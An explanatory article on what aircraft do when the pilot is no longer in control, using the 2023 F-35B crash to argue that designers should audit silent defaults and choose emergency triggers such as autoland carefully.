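# What an aircraft should do when its pilot is no longer in control

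## How an aircraft is flown and how a pilot stops being in control

An aircraft can keep flying without its pilot, as an F-35B fighter did over South Carolina in 2023 after its pilot ejected. Pilots can also lose consciousness, or lose the radio connection to an aircraft they are flying from the ground. An aircraft's default behaviour is what it does when no pilot is commanding it. It may hold its attitude (the angle of its nose and wings to the horizon), follow a course until the fuel runs out, transmit a distress call, land, or come down somewhere on purpose. Engineers have chosen and tested this behaviour on some aircraft, but on others it results from how the controls, autopilot and engines happen to work.

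### Why an aeroplane cannot stop and wait

Most vehicles can stop if something goes wrong. Many trains have a pedal or handle that applies the brakes when the driver releases it, and the rails will support the stopped train for as long as necessary. A car can usually stop too. Stopping can be dangerous, for example in a fast lane or a burning tunnel, but it normally gives somebody time to come and help.

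An aeroplane's weight rests on moving air. The lift of a wing is

L = ½ ρ V² S C,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C a coefficient that grows as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. It grows only up to a point. Beyond a certain angle the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift falls off, which is a stall. Setting lift equal to the weight W and C to its largest value gives the lowest speed at which level flight is possible: V = √(2W / ρSC). For a light aeroplane of 1,100 kilograms with 16 square metres of wing and a maximum coefficient of about 1.6, that comes to some 26 metres per second near sea level, or 94 kilometres an hour.

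If the engine stops, the aeroplane can keep up that speed only by descending. Every flight therefore ends on the ground or on water, and fuel and height determine when. A designer who leaves the controls alone when the pilot is gone is still making a decision, because the aircraft, unlike a parked car, will pass over particular people and come down in a particular place.

A helicopter can hover and land in a clearing because its rotor blades are wings that keep moving through the air even when the aircraft is still. Hovering takes a lot of power and, without automatic stabilisation, constant small corrections. The pilot makes them with a stick that tilts the rotor (the cyclic), a lever that changes the pitch of all the blades together (the collective) and pedals that control yaw, the swing of the nose to left or right. If the engine fails, the pilot must lower the collective within seconds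 so that air rushing up through the rotor keeps it turning. A helicopter with nobody at the controls may therefore have less time than an aeroplane, unless a computer is flying it. Skyryse has announced an automatic emergency landing function for both kinds of aircraft. According to AVweb's *Skyryse Plans ‘Universal’ Autoland for Helicopters, Airplanes*, certification for helicopters is to follow that of the company's first aircraft, the Skyryse One.

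### What happens when hands leave the controls

The answer depends on which of three things is steadying the aircraft: its own balance, an autopilot, or flight-control computers.

A pilot trims an aeroplane by adjusting small tabs on the tail, or the angle of the tailplane itself, until the controls need no pressure. The forces then balance, and the aircraft roughly keeps its attitude with no one on the controls. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how a stable aeroplane regains this balance in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. If the aeroplane slows down, the air coming off the wing presses down less on the tail, and the nose drops. The aeroplane then gains speed, the air presses harder on the tail, and the nose rises again. Each swing is smaller than the last until the aeroplane settles.

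A trimmed aeroplane settles within a narrow range of speeds. EAA's *Trim Speed Band*, a flight-test guide from an American association of amateur aircraft builders, defines that range as the one in which an aeroplane will fly hands-free without retrimming. Trim does not fix height or heading, and a setting can become wrong during flight, because burning fuel can shift the centre of gravity and any change of power upsets the balance. According to the FAA's *Flight Controls*, hands-off flight is possible only within a very limited combination of attitude, airspeed and power.

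An aeroplane is least stable in roll. It turns by banking, and at a bank angle φ only L cos φ of the lift L supports the weight, so the aeroplane also sinks unless something adds lift. If a gust lowers one wing, the fin in many aircraft swings the nose towards the low side, the outer wing travels faster and lifts more, and the bank steepens. The nose also drops. The resulting spiral begins gently and can end in structural failure, a crash into the ground, or both. Manufacturers mostly accept this spiral instability because they prefer it to Dutch roll, in which the nose swings from side to side as the wings rock. The FAA gives spiral instability as the reason nobody can fly an aircraft "hands off" indefinitely.

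An autopilot removes that weakness for as long as it works. It compares the aircraft's flight with targets the pilot has set, such as a height, a heading or a route, and uses motors to move the control surfaces and correct any difference. The simplest kind moves only the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. A three-axis autopilot also moves the elevator and the rudder. As SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* explains, an autopilot can act only on information that the pilot has entered. Emergency autoland, by contrast, picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops without a pilot.

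An autopilot follows the target it is given, even if that leads to a crash. In 2005, Helios Airways Flight 522 kept flying on autopilot after lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots, and it crashed when the fuel ran out. Autopilots can also disengage. Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* discusses Helios alongside Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disengaged in 2009 when frozen airspeed probes gave inconsistent readings. The pilots took over, misjudged the situation and stalled the aircraft.

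In a fly-by-wire aircraft, an electrical link replaces the cables and rods between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, and flight-control computers work out how far each surface should move. These computers can hold an aircraft very steady without steering it toward a destination. Twombly, writing for the American pilots' association AOPA, notes that with many of these systems the pilot can choose an attitude and let go, and the aircraft will hold it. Some military fighters also keep whatever speed they had when the pilot released the stick, a related feature that EAA's *Hands, Mind, and Heart* calls neutral static stability.

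*Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes how Airbus airliners behave in normal operation with the autopilot off and the sidestick in neutral. The computers hold a load factor of 1g, meaning that lift matches weight, and adjust the trim automatically even when the speed changes. If the pilot lets go in a bank steeper than 33 degrees, the computers reduce it to 33 degrees. Releasing the stick levels the wings only when the aircraft is flying too fast.

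These protections depend on working equipment. When both engines flame out, the Airbus system reverts to a simpler mode without the bank limit. If an airliner runs out of fuel with nobody in command, then just as it begins to glide, it loses some of the automatic control that keeps it steady. The computers on Boeing's 777, by contrast, resist a pilot who pushes towards a limit but do not stop the pilot from exceeding it. The 777 also loses its autopilot when its computers drop to a simpler mode.

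When a pilot lets go of the controls in a 20-degree bank, what happens next depends on the aircraft and its autopilot. A light aeroplane in trimmed flight may slowly tighten its turn into a spiral. An aircraft whose autopilot has a heading to follow rolls level on that heading and continues along it. An Airbus with its autopilot off holds the 20-degree bank and keeps circling.

### Four ways of losing control

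Ejection leaves nobody aboard, and no one can take control of an ordinary crewed fighter again. The people at risk are those on the ground, those in other aircraft, and the pilot on the way down. The aircraft can still land with little damage. In 1970 a US Air Force F-106 came down in a snow-covered field in Montana after its pilot ejected, and the damage was so light that the air force repaired it and returned it to service. That landing was unplanned, and a designer cannot assume that a pilotless aircraft will reach a suitable field.

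An incapacitated pilot is still aboard but cannot fly, for example because of illness or lack of oxygen. This puts everyone in the aircraft at risk, as well as the people below. Control may return, and how soon depends on the cause. A pilot short of oxygen may recover in thicker air if the aircraft descends in time. A pilot in cardiac arrest probably will not recover in time, so the outcome depends on whether anyone else can fly. Airliners carry a second pilot partly for this reason. In a small aircraft, a passenger may have to take over. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports on one who landed a King Air C90A safely after its pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest. Hackaday counts a few cases of passengers taking over in small aircraft, with mixed results, and none in a large airliner.

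Lost link is the loss of the radio connection through which a remote pilot commands an aircraft. ICAO's *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the UN's civil aviation agency, calls this connection the C2 link and defines it as the data link between the aircraft and the remote pilot station for managing the flight. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, attributes interruptions to interference and variation in how radio waves travel. Most remotely piloted aircraft carry no one, so the people in danger are those on the ground and in other aircraft.

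SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), from Sierra Leone's aviation authority, sets a decision time, which is the longest the link may be too poor for safe and timely control before it is declared lost. The aircraft is in a "decision state" until that time has passed, and then enters the lost-link state. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020), from the association of air traffic control providers, describes how the aircraft then changes to fully automated flight, either for a moment or until another link becomes available. The remote pilot is still well and can usually telephone the controllers to tell them which route the aircraft will fly. Lost link is therefore the most recoverable of the four cases, and the only one in which a capable pilot can explain the aircraft's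 behaviour but cannot change it.

The hardest case is a pilot who is awake and moving the controls, and some of these pilots are disoriented. The FAA lists loss of the horizon among the common causes of the spiral described above, and warns that pulling back on the stick to raise the nose only tightens the turn. Loss of control in flight, which also has many other causes, is the leading cause of fatal accidents in American general aviation and in commercial aviation worldwide, according to the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook*. A disoriented pilot can regain control within seconds by finding the horizon again or trusting the instruments. Letting go of the controls may also help if an autopilot or a protective computer can take over.

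A hostile pilot has full control and means harm. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai airliner flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv with more than 170 people on board plunged from over 30,000 feet (Cornwell and Obeid, *A pilot brawl, then a rapid descent*, 2026). It diverted to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege that the co-pilot planned to crash it into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. Emirati investigators said he had attacked the captain with the cockpit's crash axe (Khaleej Times, *FZ1073 incident*, 2026). People at the pilot's chosen target are also at risk in such cases, and control returns only if someone else takes it back. In 2006 Boeing patented an autopilot that hijackers could not switch off, but the pilots could not switch it off either, and any system that can overrule a hostile pilot can also overrule a good one by mistake.

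### The options

The table lists what a designer can have the aircraft do. The answers to "Can a pilot take over again?" apply only when there is still a pilot who could do so, which is not the case after most ejections.

| Option | What the aircraft does | What it needs | Can a pilot take over again? | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress broadcast | Transmits its emergency, identity and position | A working radio or transponder (a device that answers radar), and someone to receive the signal | Yes | Depends on the flight path, which the broadcast does not alter |
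| Holding course | Keeps its heading and height, or follows the route already entered | A working autopilot or flight-control computers, and fuel | Yes, until the fuel runs out | People aboard, and people wherever the fuel runs out |
| Loitering | Circles in a set place, waiting for a command or for the link to return | Navigation, clear airspace and fuel | Yes, until the fuel runs out | Nearby aircraft, and people under the circle |
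| Automatic landing at base | Flies home, lands and stops | Landing equipment, enough fuel to get home and a free runway | Yes, until late in the approach | People aboard, and people near the base |
| Automatic landing elsewhere | Flies to another suitable airfield, lands and stops | The same, plus a way of choosing the airfield | Yes, until late in the approach | People aboard, and people near an airfield that may have had little warning |
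| Ditching | Comes down on water on purpose | Water within reach, clear of shipping | Only until late in the descent | Anyone aboard, and people on boats |
| Flight termination | Ends the flight on purpose, so that the wreckage stays within a chosen area | An area with few or no people in it, and a reliable means of ending the flight | Usually not | Anyone aboard, and anyone in the chosen area |

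An aircraft can broadcast a distress call while following any of the other options, whether it is circling, approaching a runway or descending to the sea. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) describes an emergency system that already combines communication with landing. The system, which American and European regulators have approved for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro, a single-engined turboprop, selects an airport, communicates with air traffic control and lands the aircraft. The other options require different flight paths, so an aircraft can follow only one at a time, though it can loiter first and land later if it has enough fuel.

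## Establish what the aircraft does when nothing has been specified

Before choosing among these options, a designer needs to know which of them the aircraft already carries out by default. A default that nobody specified is a silent default. The F-35B that flew on without its pilot in 2023 may have been following one, and the Marine Corps has published enough of its investigation to show what such a flight looks like.

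### The F-35B flight of 17 September 2023

The F-35B is a single-seat fighter that can fly like an ordinary jet. It can also hover and land vertically, using a large fan in its fuselage and turning its engine nozzle downwards. The pilot presses a button to switch between conventional mode and short take-off and vertical landing (STOVL) mode. Most of what the public knows about the flight comes from the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap of MAG-31, VMFAT-501* (2024).

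Two jets took off from Joint Base Charleston in South Carolina at about 12:45 to practise air combat, and came back through cloud and rain. On the approach the lead pilot lowered the landing gear and changed to STOVL mode. At 13:32:05 an electrical fault disabled both main radios, the transponder and two navigation aids. The pilot lost his helmet display, which shows height, speed and attitude, three times in less than a minute. He broke off the approach, started to climb, raised the gear and pressed the button to return to conventional mode. The jet did not seem to respond. The flight manual defines an aircraft that "fails to respond properly to pilot inputs" as out of control, and the pilot must eject if this happens below 6,000 feet. He ejected at 13:32:46, at 1,746 feet and 243 knots (450 kilometres an hour).

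The mode change finished five seconds later. The investigating officer concluded that the pilot had misread the situation under extremely challenging conditions and left an aircraft that could still fly.

The empty jet climbed to 9,329 feet in a shallow left turn towards the north, with its nose about 10 degrees up. Controllers following it on radar saw its ground speed fall to 160 knots and then rise rapidly to 400. About 11 minutes after the ejection, it rolled into a shallow descending right turn and clipped the tops of trees. It crashed 64 nautical miles (119 kilometres) north-east of the base, 11 minutes and 21 seconds after the pilot ejected. According to The Aviationist's *How 41 Seconds Changed the Life of a Marine F-35B Pilot* (2025), it hit the ground at about 550 knots (635 miles an hour).

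The failed transponder hampered the search, and searchers found the wreck at 16:45 the next day. The crash injured nobody on the ground, but it destroyed trees and crops. The squadron's first incident report put the loss of the aircraft at about $100 million, while PBS gives a price of about $109 million for one F-35B. Crews removed more than 2,100 tons of contaminated soil and debris during the clean-up, which took 17 days and cost about $2.14 million.

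### Two official explanations

The Marine Corps offered its first explanation four days after the crash. AP's *Marines say F-35 feature to protect pilot could explain why it flew* reported that the service did not yet know why the jet had kept flying, but said its flight-control software would have worked to hold it steady with no hands on the controls. If the jet was in stable level flight, the software would work to keep it there. In an established climb or descent, it would hold 1g until commanded otherwise. The Marines said the feature was there to save pilots who were incapacitated or had lost track of their situation. They added that it "appeared to work as advertised" and had carried the jet away from the densely populated area around the airport.

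The investigating officer agreed that the flight-control system had kept the jet trimmed, but he found that the aircraft was "not coupled to specific flight parameters". Its attitude slowly drifted, changing its height, speed and heading until the jet could no longer stay in the air. *2nd Marine Aircraft Wing releases command investigation into F-35B Lightning II mishap* (Graham, 2024), the Marines' October 2024 announcement of the results, repeated the point about stability but left out the drift.

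Both explanations can be true, because the computers can correct for each gust within moments and still let a small error build up over minutes. A banked aircraft turns at a rate of g tan φ / V, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, φ the bank angle and V the speed. At 170 metres per second, roughly the jet's average, a bank of only two degrees turns an aircraft by nearly 80 degrees in 11 minutes and 21 seconds. A pilot who regains consciousness after a minute will hardly notice the change in heading, but in an empty aircraft the error grows until the flight ends.

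The feature also preserves whatever the aircraft was doing when the pilot stopped flying, safe or not. This pilot ejected while climbing, but shortly before, according to The Aviationist, he had been about 750 feet above the ground and descending at about 800 feet a minute. If he had ejected then, and the software had held that descent, the jet would have hit the ground in under a minute, on or near the airport. The good outcome the Marines pointed to therefore owed a good deal to timing. Albright (2025), a pilot who wrote a case study of the accident, called the Marines very lucky that the jet had not come down in a populated area. When the pilot, Colonel Charles Del Pizzo, landed by parachute in somebody's back garden, his biggest fear was that he had hurt someone, he said in an interview quoted in The War Zone's *Sacked Marine Pilot Whose F-35B Flew Without Him After Ejecting*.

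### Did anyone choose this for an empty aircraft?

The public record does not settle this, but it does show that the designers had considered an F-35 without a pilot. The aircraft erases its secure communications when the pilot ejects, so the designers had a signal that the seat had gone and used it to trigger one action.

In a hover, the F-35B can fire the ejection seat by itself. Graham Tomlinson, a test pilot quoted in The War Zone's *The F-35B Can Eject Its Pilot Automatically*, explained that in simulations, a break in the shaft that drives the lift fan turned the hovering jet over, nose down, in less than two seconds, too fast for any pilot to react.

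It is still unknown what the designers intended the jet to do next if it could still fly. The Marines' 2023 statement described the steadying software only as protection for a pilot still aboard. Such a feature can protect the pilot well and then keep running in an empty aircraft because nobody arranged for it to stop.

The general who ordered the investigation listed 17 subjects for it to cover, from the pilot's history to the weather. They included a description of the flight path, but not whether an empty jet should fly one like it. None of the readable recommendations addresses flight after ejection. They deal with matters such as loose fasteners, radio controls, training on the standby display and the manual's definition of an out-of-control aircraft. However, the Marines blacked out all of one recommendation and parts of several others, and they did not publish the results of two further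 inquiries, so someone may have raised the issue in material that isn't public. In the readable text, the investigating officer used the long flight mainly as evidence about the pilot, citing it as one reason for judging the ejection inappropriate.

### Why a silent default is a design decision

The argument has three premises: an aircraft in the air must do something when its pilot is gone, its designers could have foreseen that this would happen, and they could have made it do something else. If all three are true, the designers decided the aircraft's behaviour when they released the design, even if they never discussed or deliberated about it. "Decided" here means that people with the knowledge and power to settle the matter did so, and that others may fairly ask for their reasons.

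The first premise holds for every aircraft, since none can stop and wait in the air indefinitely. The second is hard to deny for an aircraft with an ejection seat, a single pilot or a radio link. The third depends on the aircraft. The builder of a light aeroplane controlled by cables and pulleys can offer few alternatives, whereas the designers of a fly-by-wire fighter have computers that can already move every control surface. Even then, a failure may limit the options. The F-35B had lost its radios and some of its navigation aids, which may have made an automatic landing impossible that afternoon. A turn towards the Atlantic, where it had just been training, would have been simpler, though the published findings do not establish whether the damaged jet could have steered there.

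Software engineers have treated gaps of this kind as errors for more than thirty years. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) defined criteria for finding mistakes in the requirements of software that controls physical equipment. One concern was what a system does when an expected input never arrives.

Two of them had worked out the logic earlier. In the scheme of Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, each requirement joins a trigger to an output, and the link runs both ways: the output must occur when the trigger does, and must not occur otherwise. If C₁ to Cₙ are all the trigger conditions, a complete specification satisfies

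C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ = true,

where ∨ means "or". In other words, at least one condition holds whatever happens. Suppose that one requirement covers readings above 5. Another must then cover readings of 5 or less, and a third must cover the case in which no reading arrives at all. No observable event may leave the program's behaviour undetermined.

A rule about something not happening also needs a starting point. "If there is no input for ten seconds, sound an alarm" is incomplete because the ten seconds could begin at any moment. The count must start from an event the software can observe, such as the last input. "If the pilot is inactive" is too vague for a requirement and should be replaced with a condition a computer can check, such as "if 60 seconds pass after the last control movement."

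In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a stick that nobody is holding sends a neutral signal, just as it does when a pilot is content with the flight path and has let go. One rule, to hold 1g when the stick is in neutral, covers both situations and so passes the formal test. But the rule assumes that somebody is in the seat and will move the stick when necessary. Jaffe and Leveson wanted engineers to write such assumptions down and, where a mistake could be serious, to have the software check them during operation. They cite a fly-by-wire aircraft that crashed after a mechanical fault produced accelerations that the flight-control computer had not been programmed to handle.

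The theory supports the second premise best, because it gives designers a routine way to find cases they have overlooked, which makes it harder for them to claim they could not have known. It helps much less in judging whether the answer to a case is good. Jaffe and Leveson acknowledge that as few as two requirements can pass the logical test, and "in all other cases, carry on" would fill any gap. Logic also cannot show that leaving a case open is as serious as deciding it badly, and the first objection starts from this point.

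### Objections

Designers are responsible for what an empty jet does, even if they never planned for it. Many people think it worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. On this view, a designer who programs the jet to fly to a certain field must answer for anyone it hits there, while one who never considered the case has only failed to prevent an accident. But this distinction suits a bystander better than a designer, who helped create the danger. The F-35B travelled 64 nautical miles because its own flight-control system kept it flying. Designers are also responsible for settling such questions, as a lifeguard is responsible for watching the water, so having done nothing is no excuse. Knowledge and intention still affect how much we blame people, and an engineer who overlooked a danger is less culpable than one who saw it and ignored it.

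A better version of the objection is that if a designer sends empty aircraft along a chosen path, a family living under it can complain that a drifting jet would probably have missed them. That is a good reason to be wary of steering towards anyone, and it may lead a designer to prefer an aircraft that simply flies straight ahead. But a drifting jet also puts families at risk, and which ones depends on the angle of its wings when the pilot left. The designer must compare both paths to know which endangers fewer people.

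Others will say that this case is too rare to justify engineers' limited time. Pilots seldom abandon an aircraft that goes on flying for long, although one left a MiG-23 that did so in 1989. Jaffe and Leveson accept that a fully complete specification may be unnecessary and uneconomical for some applications, but they require engineers to find the specification's limits before deciding what to leave out.

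Some invented numbers show why the order matters. Suppose that a fleet will see two such flights in its service life, and that each has a one-in-fifty chance of hitting an occupied building. The expected number of such crashes is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. That might not justify fitting an automatic landing system to every jet, but it could easily justify a week in the simulator, without which nobody has much basis for the one-in-fifty estimate. Two flights may also be too few. If the software treats an empty seat and an unconscious pilot alike, as the Marines' description suggests, the designer has to count both kinds of flight.

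The third objection, and the most serious, comes from experience with automation. Any new function can break or start when it should not. A false activation could take a healthy aircraft away from a capable pilot seconds before landing. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, writes that most accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or a change from one operating mode to another. An emergency mode adds more such changes. By then, she and her colleagues had extended their original 26 completeness criteria to nearly 60, and many of the recent additions dealt with human-computer interaction and confusion about modes.

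Another automatic function might have made things worse for the pilot in the Charleston accident. He was in the middle of a mode change and could not tell whether it was working. According to The War Zone, more than 25 warning messages had appeared in one burst.

But the F-35 also shows how designers can limit automation. They gave its automatic ejection system great authority, but only in one variant and only when a human would be too slow. A function that starts only after an ejection is similarly limited, because it cannot overrule a pilot who has already left, provided the aircraft detects the ejection reliably. The risk is greater with an unconscious pilot, because the aircraft may be wrong about the pilot's condition.

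The expense of preparing for rare cases and the danger of faulty automation are both good reasons for a simple default, and reluctance to redirect harm also supports one. Holding the wings level on a constant heading may be enough, and sometimes it is best to leave the existing behaviour alone. But designers still need to find out what that behaviour is, because each of these reasons depends on comparing it with an alternative. Only the plain claim that omissions count for less than actions would excuse an unexamined default, and that claim fails for people whose job is to examine the design. Designers would have a better excuse if the case had been unforeseeable, or if investigating it would have taken more effort than the harm at stake justified. Neither is plausible for a fighter, because its ejection seat makes flight without a pilot foreseeable and its simulator gives designers a practical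 way to study it.

### How to run the audit

The audit is a table with a row for each combination of three things:

- the way control is lost: ejection, incapacitation, lost link, disorientation or a hostile pilot;
- the flight phase, such as take-off, climb, cruise, combat manoeuvring, hover, approach or missed approach;
- the flight-control mode, including autopilot on, autopilot off, each simpler mode that the computers fall back on after a failure, and the seconds spent changing from one mode to another.

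Combining five ways, seven phases and four modes would make 140 rows. Many will be impossible; for example, nobody ejects from a remotely piloted aircraft. The designer can merge other rows, but only after checking that the aircraft behaves the same way in each.

For each remaining row, first look for a written requirement. If there is none, ask the flight-control engineers to predict what the aircraft will do, then run the case in a simulator with nobody touching the controls. Repeat it with different bank angles, power settings and fuel loads. For an ejection, subtract the weight of the pilot and seat and add the drag of the open cockpit. Continue each run until the aircraft reaches the ground. Someone who watched only the first two minutes of the F-35B's flight would have seen a steady aircraft and missed the drift that mattered.

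The entry should give the flight path, how long the flight lasts, where it ends, what the aircraft transmits and whether a pilot can take over again. It should also give the evidence, because a written requirement, a simulator run and an engineer's guess are not equally reliable. The few rows below for the F-35B use only the public record, and the manufacturer can presumably fill in more.

| How control is lost | Flight phase | Flight-control mode | What the jet does | Evidence |
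|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection | Missed approach, climbing | Changing from STOVL to conventional | Completes the change, climbs, drifts and crashes after 11 min 21 s | One accident |
| Automatic ejection | Hover, with a broken lift-fan shaft | STOVL | Turns over, nose down, in under two seconds | Simulations described by a test pilot |
| Ejection | Hover, with lift fan and engine working | STOVL | Unknown | None |
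| Incapacitation | Level flight | Unclear | Tries to stay level | Marine Corps statement of 2023 |
| Incapacitation | Established descent | Unclear | Holds 1g in the descent until somebody commands something else | Marine Corps statement of 2023 |
| Incapacitation | Any | Simpler mode after a failure | Unknown | None |

The descent row needs attention first. By the Marines' description, a feature meant to save an unconscious pilot would keep the jet descending until it hit the ground, unless another system pulled it up. A reviewer could easily miss this in a general description of the software.

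*Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' plain-English version of their criteria, lists questions to ask about every row. Has anyone specified the response when an expected input does not arrive, including how long to wait and when to start timing? Does every path out of a hazardous state lead to a low-risk state? Which missing inputs could create a hazard or prevent a recovery? For the F-35B in a descent, the missing input is a pull on the stick.

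Rows marked "unknown" should stay in the table. Leveson describes experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse at solving it than people given no description. The first group assumed the description was complete. In a related study using fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system can fail, even experts overlooked causes that the researcher had left out. An audit that lists only tested cases encourages the same mistake, so each unknown row needs a named engineer and a deadline for running the case.

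## Decide what counts as the pilot no longer being in control

A designer who wants to replace a silent default needs a trigger, the signal or condition that starts the chosen behaviour. No instrument directly measures whether a pilot is in control, so the designer has to decide how much to infer from signals such as an ejection seat firing or nobody touching the panel for ten minutes. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false activations but may start the behaviour too late.

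### The possible triggers

The table runs roughly from the most certain evidence to the least.

| Trigger | What it detects | What it misses | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection signal | A seat leaving the aircraft | Every pilot who stays aboard | A fraction of a second |
| Button | Somebody's decision that the pilot cannot fly | A lone pilot who faints without warning | Seconds after the press, but people may take minutes to notice a problem |
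| Low cabin pressure | Thin air in the cabin | Illness, disorientation and every other cause | Almost none once pressure passes the limit |
| No response to a prompt | Nobody answering a question on the screen | A confused pilot who can still press a button | The quiet period before the prompt, plus the time allowed for an answer |
| No control input | Controls that nobody has moved | A pilot who has slumped against them | Many minutes in cruise |
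| Body or eye sensors | Closed eyes, an odd gaze or an abnormal pulse | Intentions, and conditions that leave no such sign | Seconds, in principle |

An ejection signal is close to proof that the pilot is no longer in control, but it should be sent only when the seat has left the aircraft or, in a two-seat aircraft, when both seats have. In 2019 a passenger in the back of a French Rafale fighter ejected by accident. The pilot's seat should have fired too, but it failed to, and he landed the jet. An aircraft designed to take over when someone pulled the handle would have started flying itself with a capable pilot aboard.

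A button lets someone on board judge whether the pilot is no longer in control. Garmin, an American avionics company, makes an emergency autoland system that more than 2,000 aircraft now carry, according to Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights*. AOPA's *Hands off*, written shortly before the system's certification, describes two versions of the button that activates it. On the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop, the button is under a guard on the panel in front of the passenger and works almost at once. On the Cirrus Vision Jet, a recessed red button is in the ceiling, within reach of the front and middle rows, and the system waits a few seconds so that the pilot can override an accidental press. In an airliner, the second pilot makes much of this judgement. A working paper published by ICAO describes how the pilot who is not flying watches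 the other for errors or failing judgement, and can quickly take over.

A pressure sensor measures the air, so it gives only indirect evidence of the pilot's condition. It will react even if the crew have put on oxygen masks and can still fly. In December 2025, emergency autoland took over a King Air after a loss of pressure, although the crew were able to fly it.

Untouched controls are even weaker evidence that the pilot is no longer in control, because an autopilot does most of the flying in cruise. In 2024 a Lufthansa airliner flew over Spain for ten minutes with nobody at the controls because the co-pilot had fainted while the captain was in the toilet, according to Enikos' *Στο μικροσκόπιο εκ νέου οι όροι για την ασφάλεια του πιλοτηρίου*, a Greek article based on Guardian reporting. A timer short enough to detect that case would also go off on many ordinary flights.

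Eye tracking might show sooner that a pilot is no longer in control. Air-Guardian, a research system from MIT, tracks where pilots are looking and identifies moments when their attention diverges from the machine's. But gaze is weak evidence on its own, because a pilot who looks away from the instruments may be searching for another aircraft.

Designers can also base the trigger on how the aircraft is flying instead of on the pilot's condition. Garmin's Electronic Stability and Protection nudges the controls when the aircraft flies too fast or too slowly, or banks too steeply. If it does this for more than half of a 20-second period, the autopilot engages and levels the aircraft. If nobody switches off the automatic leveling, emergency autoland eventually begins. This sequence can catch a disoriented pilot, whom most of the triggers in the table would miss, but not one who faints while the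 autopilot is holding the aircraft level, because nothing is wrong with the flight path.

### How long a prompt can wait

Garmin's emergency descent mode, which takes the aircraft down to breathable air, has two triggers, according to AOPA. The first is inactivity. If the pilot does not touch the panel or the flight controls for a set time, the displays show "Are you alert?", and if nobody presses a button, the system treats the pilot as incapacitated and starts the descent. On aircraft with emergency autoland, a landing can follow. The second trigger is a pressurisation failure, after which the system descends immediately without showing the question.

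It skips the question because people cannot function for long in thin air. Pilots call how long someone can still act sensibly the time of useful consciousness, and the second column below gives the FAA's figures for it. The third column shows how long the aircraft would fly without a pilot who could act sensibly if the system allowed ten minutes of silence and then one minute for an answer. Both timings are assumptions, and the third column gives the worst case, in which the pilot last touched the panel just as the oxygen ran short.

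| Altitude (feet) | Time of useful consciousness | Time without a useful pilot before the descent |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 20 to 30 minutes | None |
| 25,000 | 3 to 5 minutes | 6 to 8 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1 to 2 minutes | 9 to 10 minutes |
| 35,000 | 30 to 60 seconds | 10 minutes or more |
| 40,000 | 15 to 20 seconds | Nearly 11 minutes |

A sudden loss of pressure can halve the times in the second column.

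Shortening the wait does not help much. For the descent to start at 30,000 feet while the pilot can still act, the period without pilot input and the time allowed for an answer would have to total about a minute. A pilot with nothing else to touch would then see about 240 prompts on a four-hour cruise, and would soon press the button without reading the question. Prompts are better suited to a stroke or a faint in level flight, where the autopilot can keep the aircraft safe for some minutes.

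A pilot who is short of oxygen may also answer the prompt. Lack of oxygen makes people confused, and sometimes cheerful, before they pass out. The crew of Helios Flight 522 mistook a cabin pressure warning for a different alarm. A trigger that acts directly on cabin pressure does not depend on an impaired pilot to interpret a warning.

### How often pilots become incapacitated

FAA researchers counted 39 incapacitations and 11 milder impairments among American airline pilots between 1993 and 1998. That came to 0.058 events per 100,000 flight hours, or about one every 1.7 million hours.

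The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted far more, about one incapacitation in every 34,000 flights on large airliners between 2010 and 2014. If those flights lasted two hours on average, that is one in 68,000 hours, about 25 times the American rate. Much of the gap probably comes from what each agency counted. The most common cause in the Australian reports was stomach illness, followed by dazzle from lasers pointed at the cockpit. An airline pilot with food poisoning can hand over to a colleague, and the flight usually carries on as planned.

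Neither rate fits the small aircraft that carry emergency autoland, because many of them have only one pilot. The Australian bureau received fewer reports from general aviation, which covers private and most other small-scale flying, but about 70 per cent of those events affected the flight, for example by leading to a return to the departure airfield or a crash. The figures don't include pilots who fall ill alone, recover and tell nobody.

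### Why most activations may be false

Suppose that a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, which is close to the American rate. Suppose too that the trigger catches every case but misfires once in 100,000 hours. Over a million hours it will start once for a real emergency and ten times by mistake, so ten activations in eleven are false. In general, the share of activations that are real is

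d·i / (d·i + f),

where i is the rate of incapacitation, d the fraction of cases the trigger detects and f the rate of misfires.

A trigger with this poor an overall record would still seem very reliable to individual pilots. One who flew 20,000 hours in a career would have less than a one-in-five chance of ever seeing it misfire. But real incapacitation is rarer still. With the Australian rate of one in 68,000 hours, about 60 per cent of activations would be real, but most of the real ones would involve a sick airline pilot with a healthy colleague in the next seat.

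The sum also sets a limit on how much harm a false activation may do. If a real activation prevents harm B on average and a false one causes harm C, the trigger does more good than harm only when

d·i·B > f·C.

With the assumed figures, C must be less than a tenth of B.

Giving the pilot a few seconds to cancel can reduce false activations as much as a sensor a hundred times more reliable would. Suppose capable pilots cancel 99 of every 100 false activations in time, and incapacitated pilots cancel none. Over a million hours, that leaves one real activation and an average of 0.1 false ones, so ten in eleven of the activations that continue are now real.

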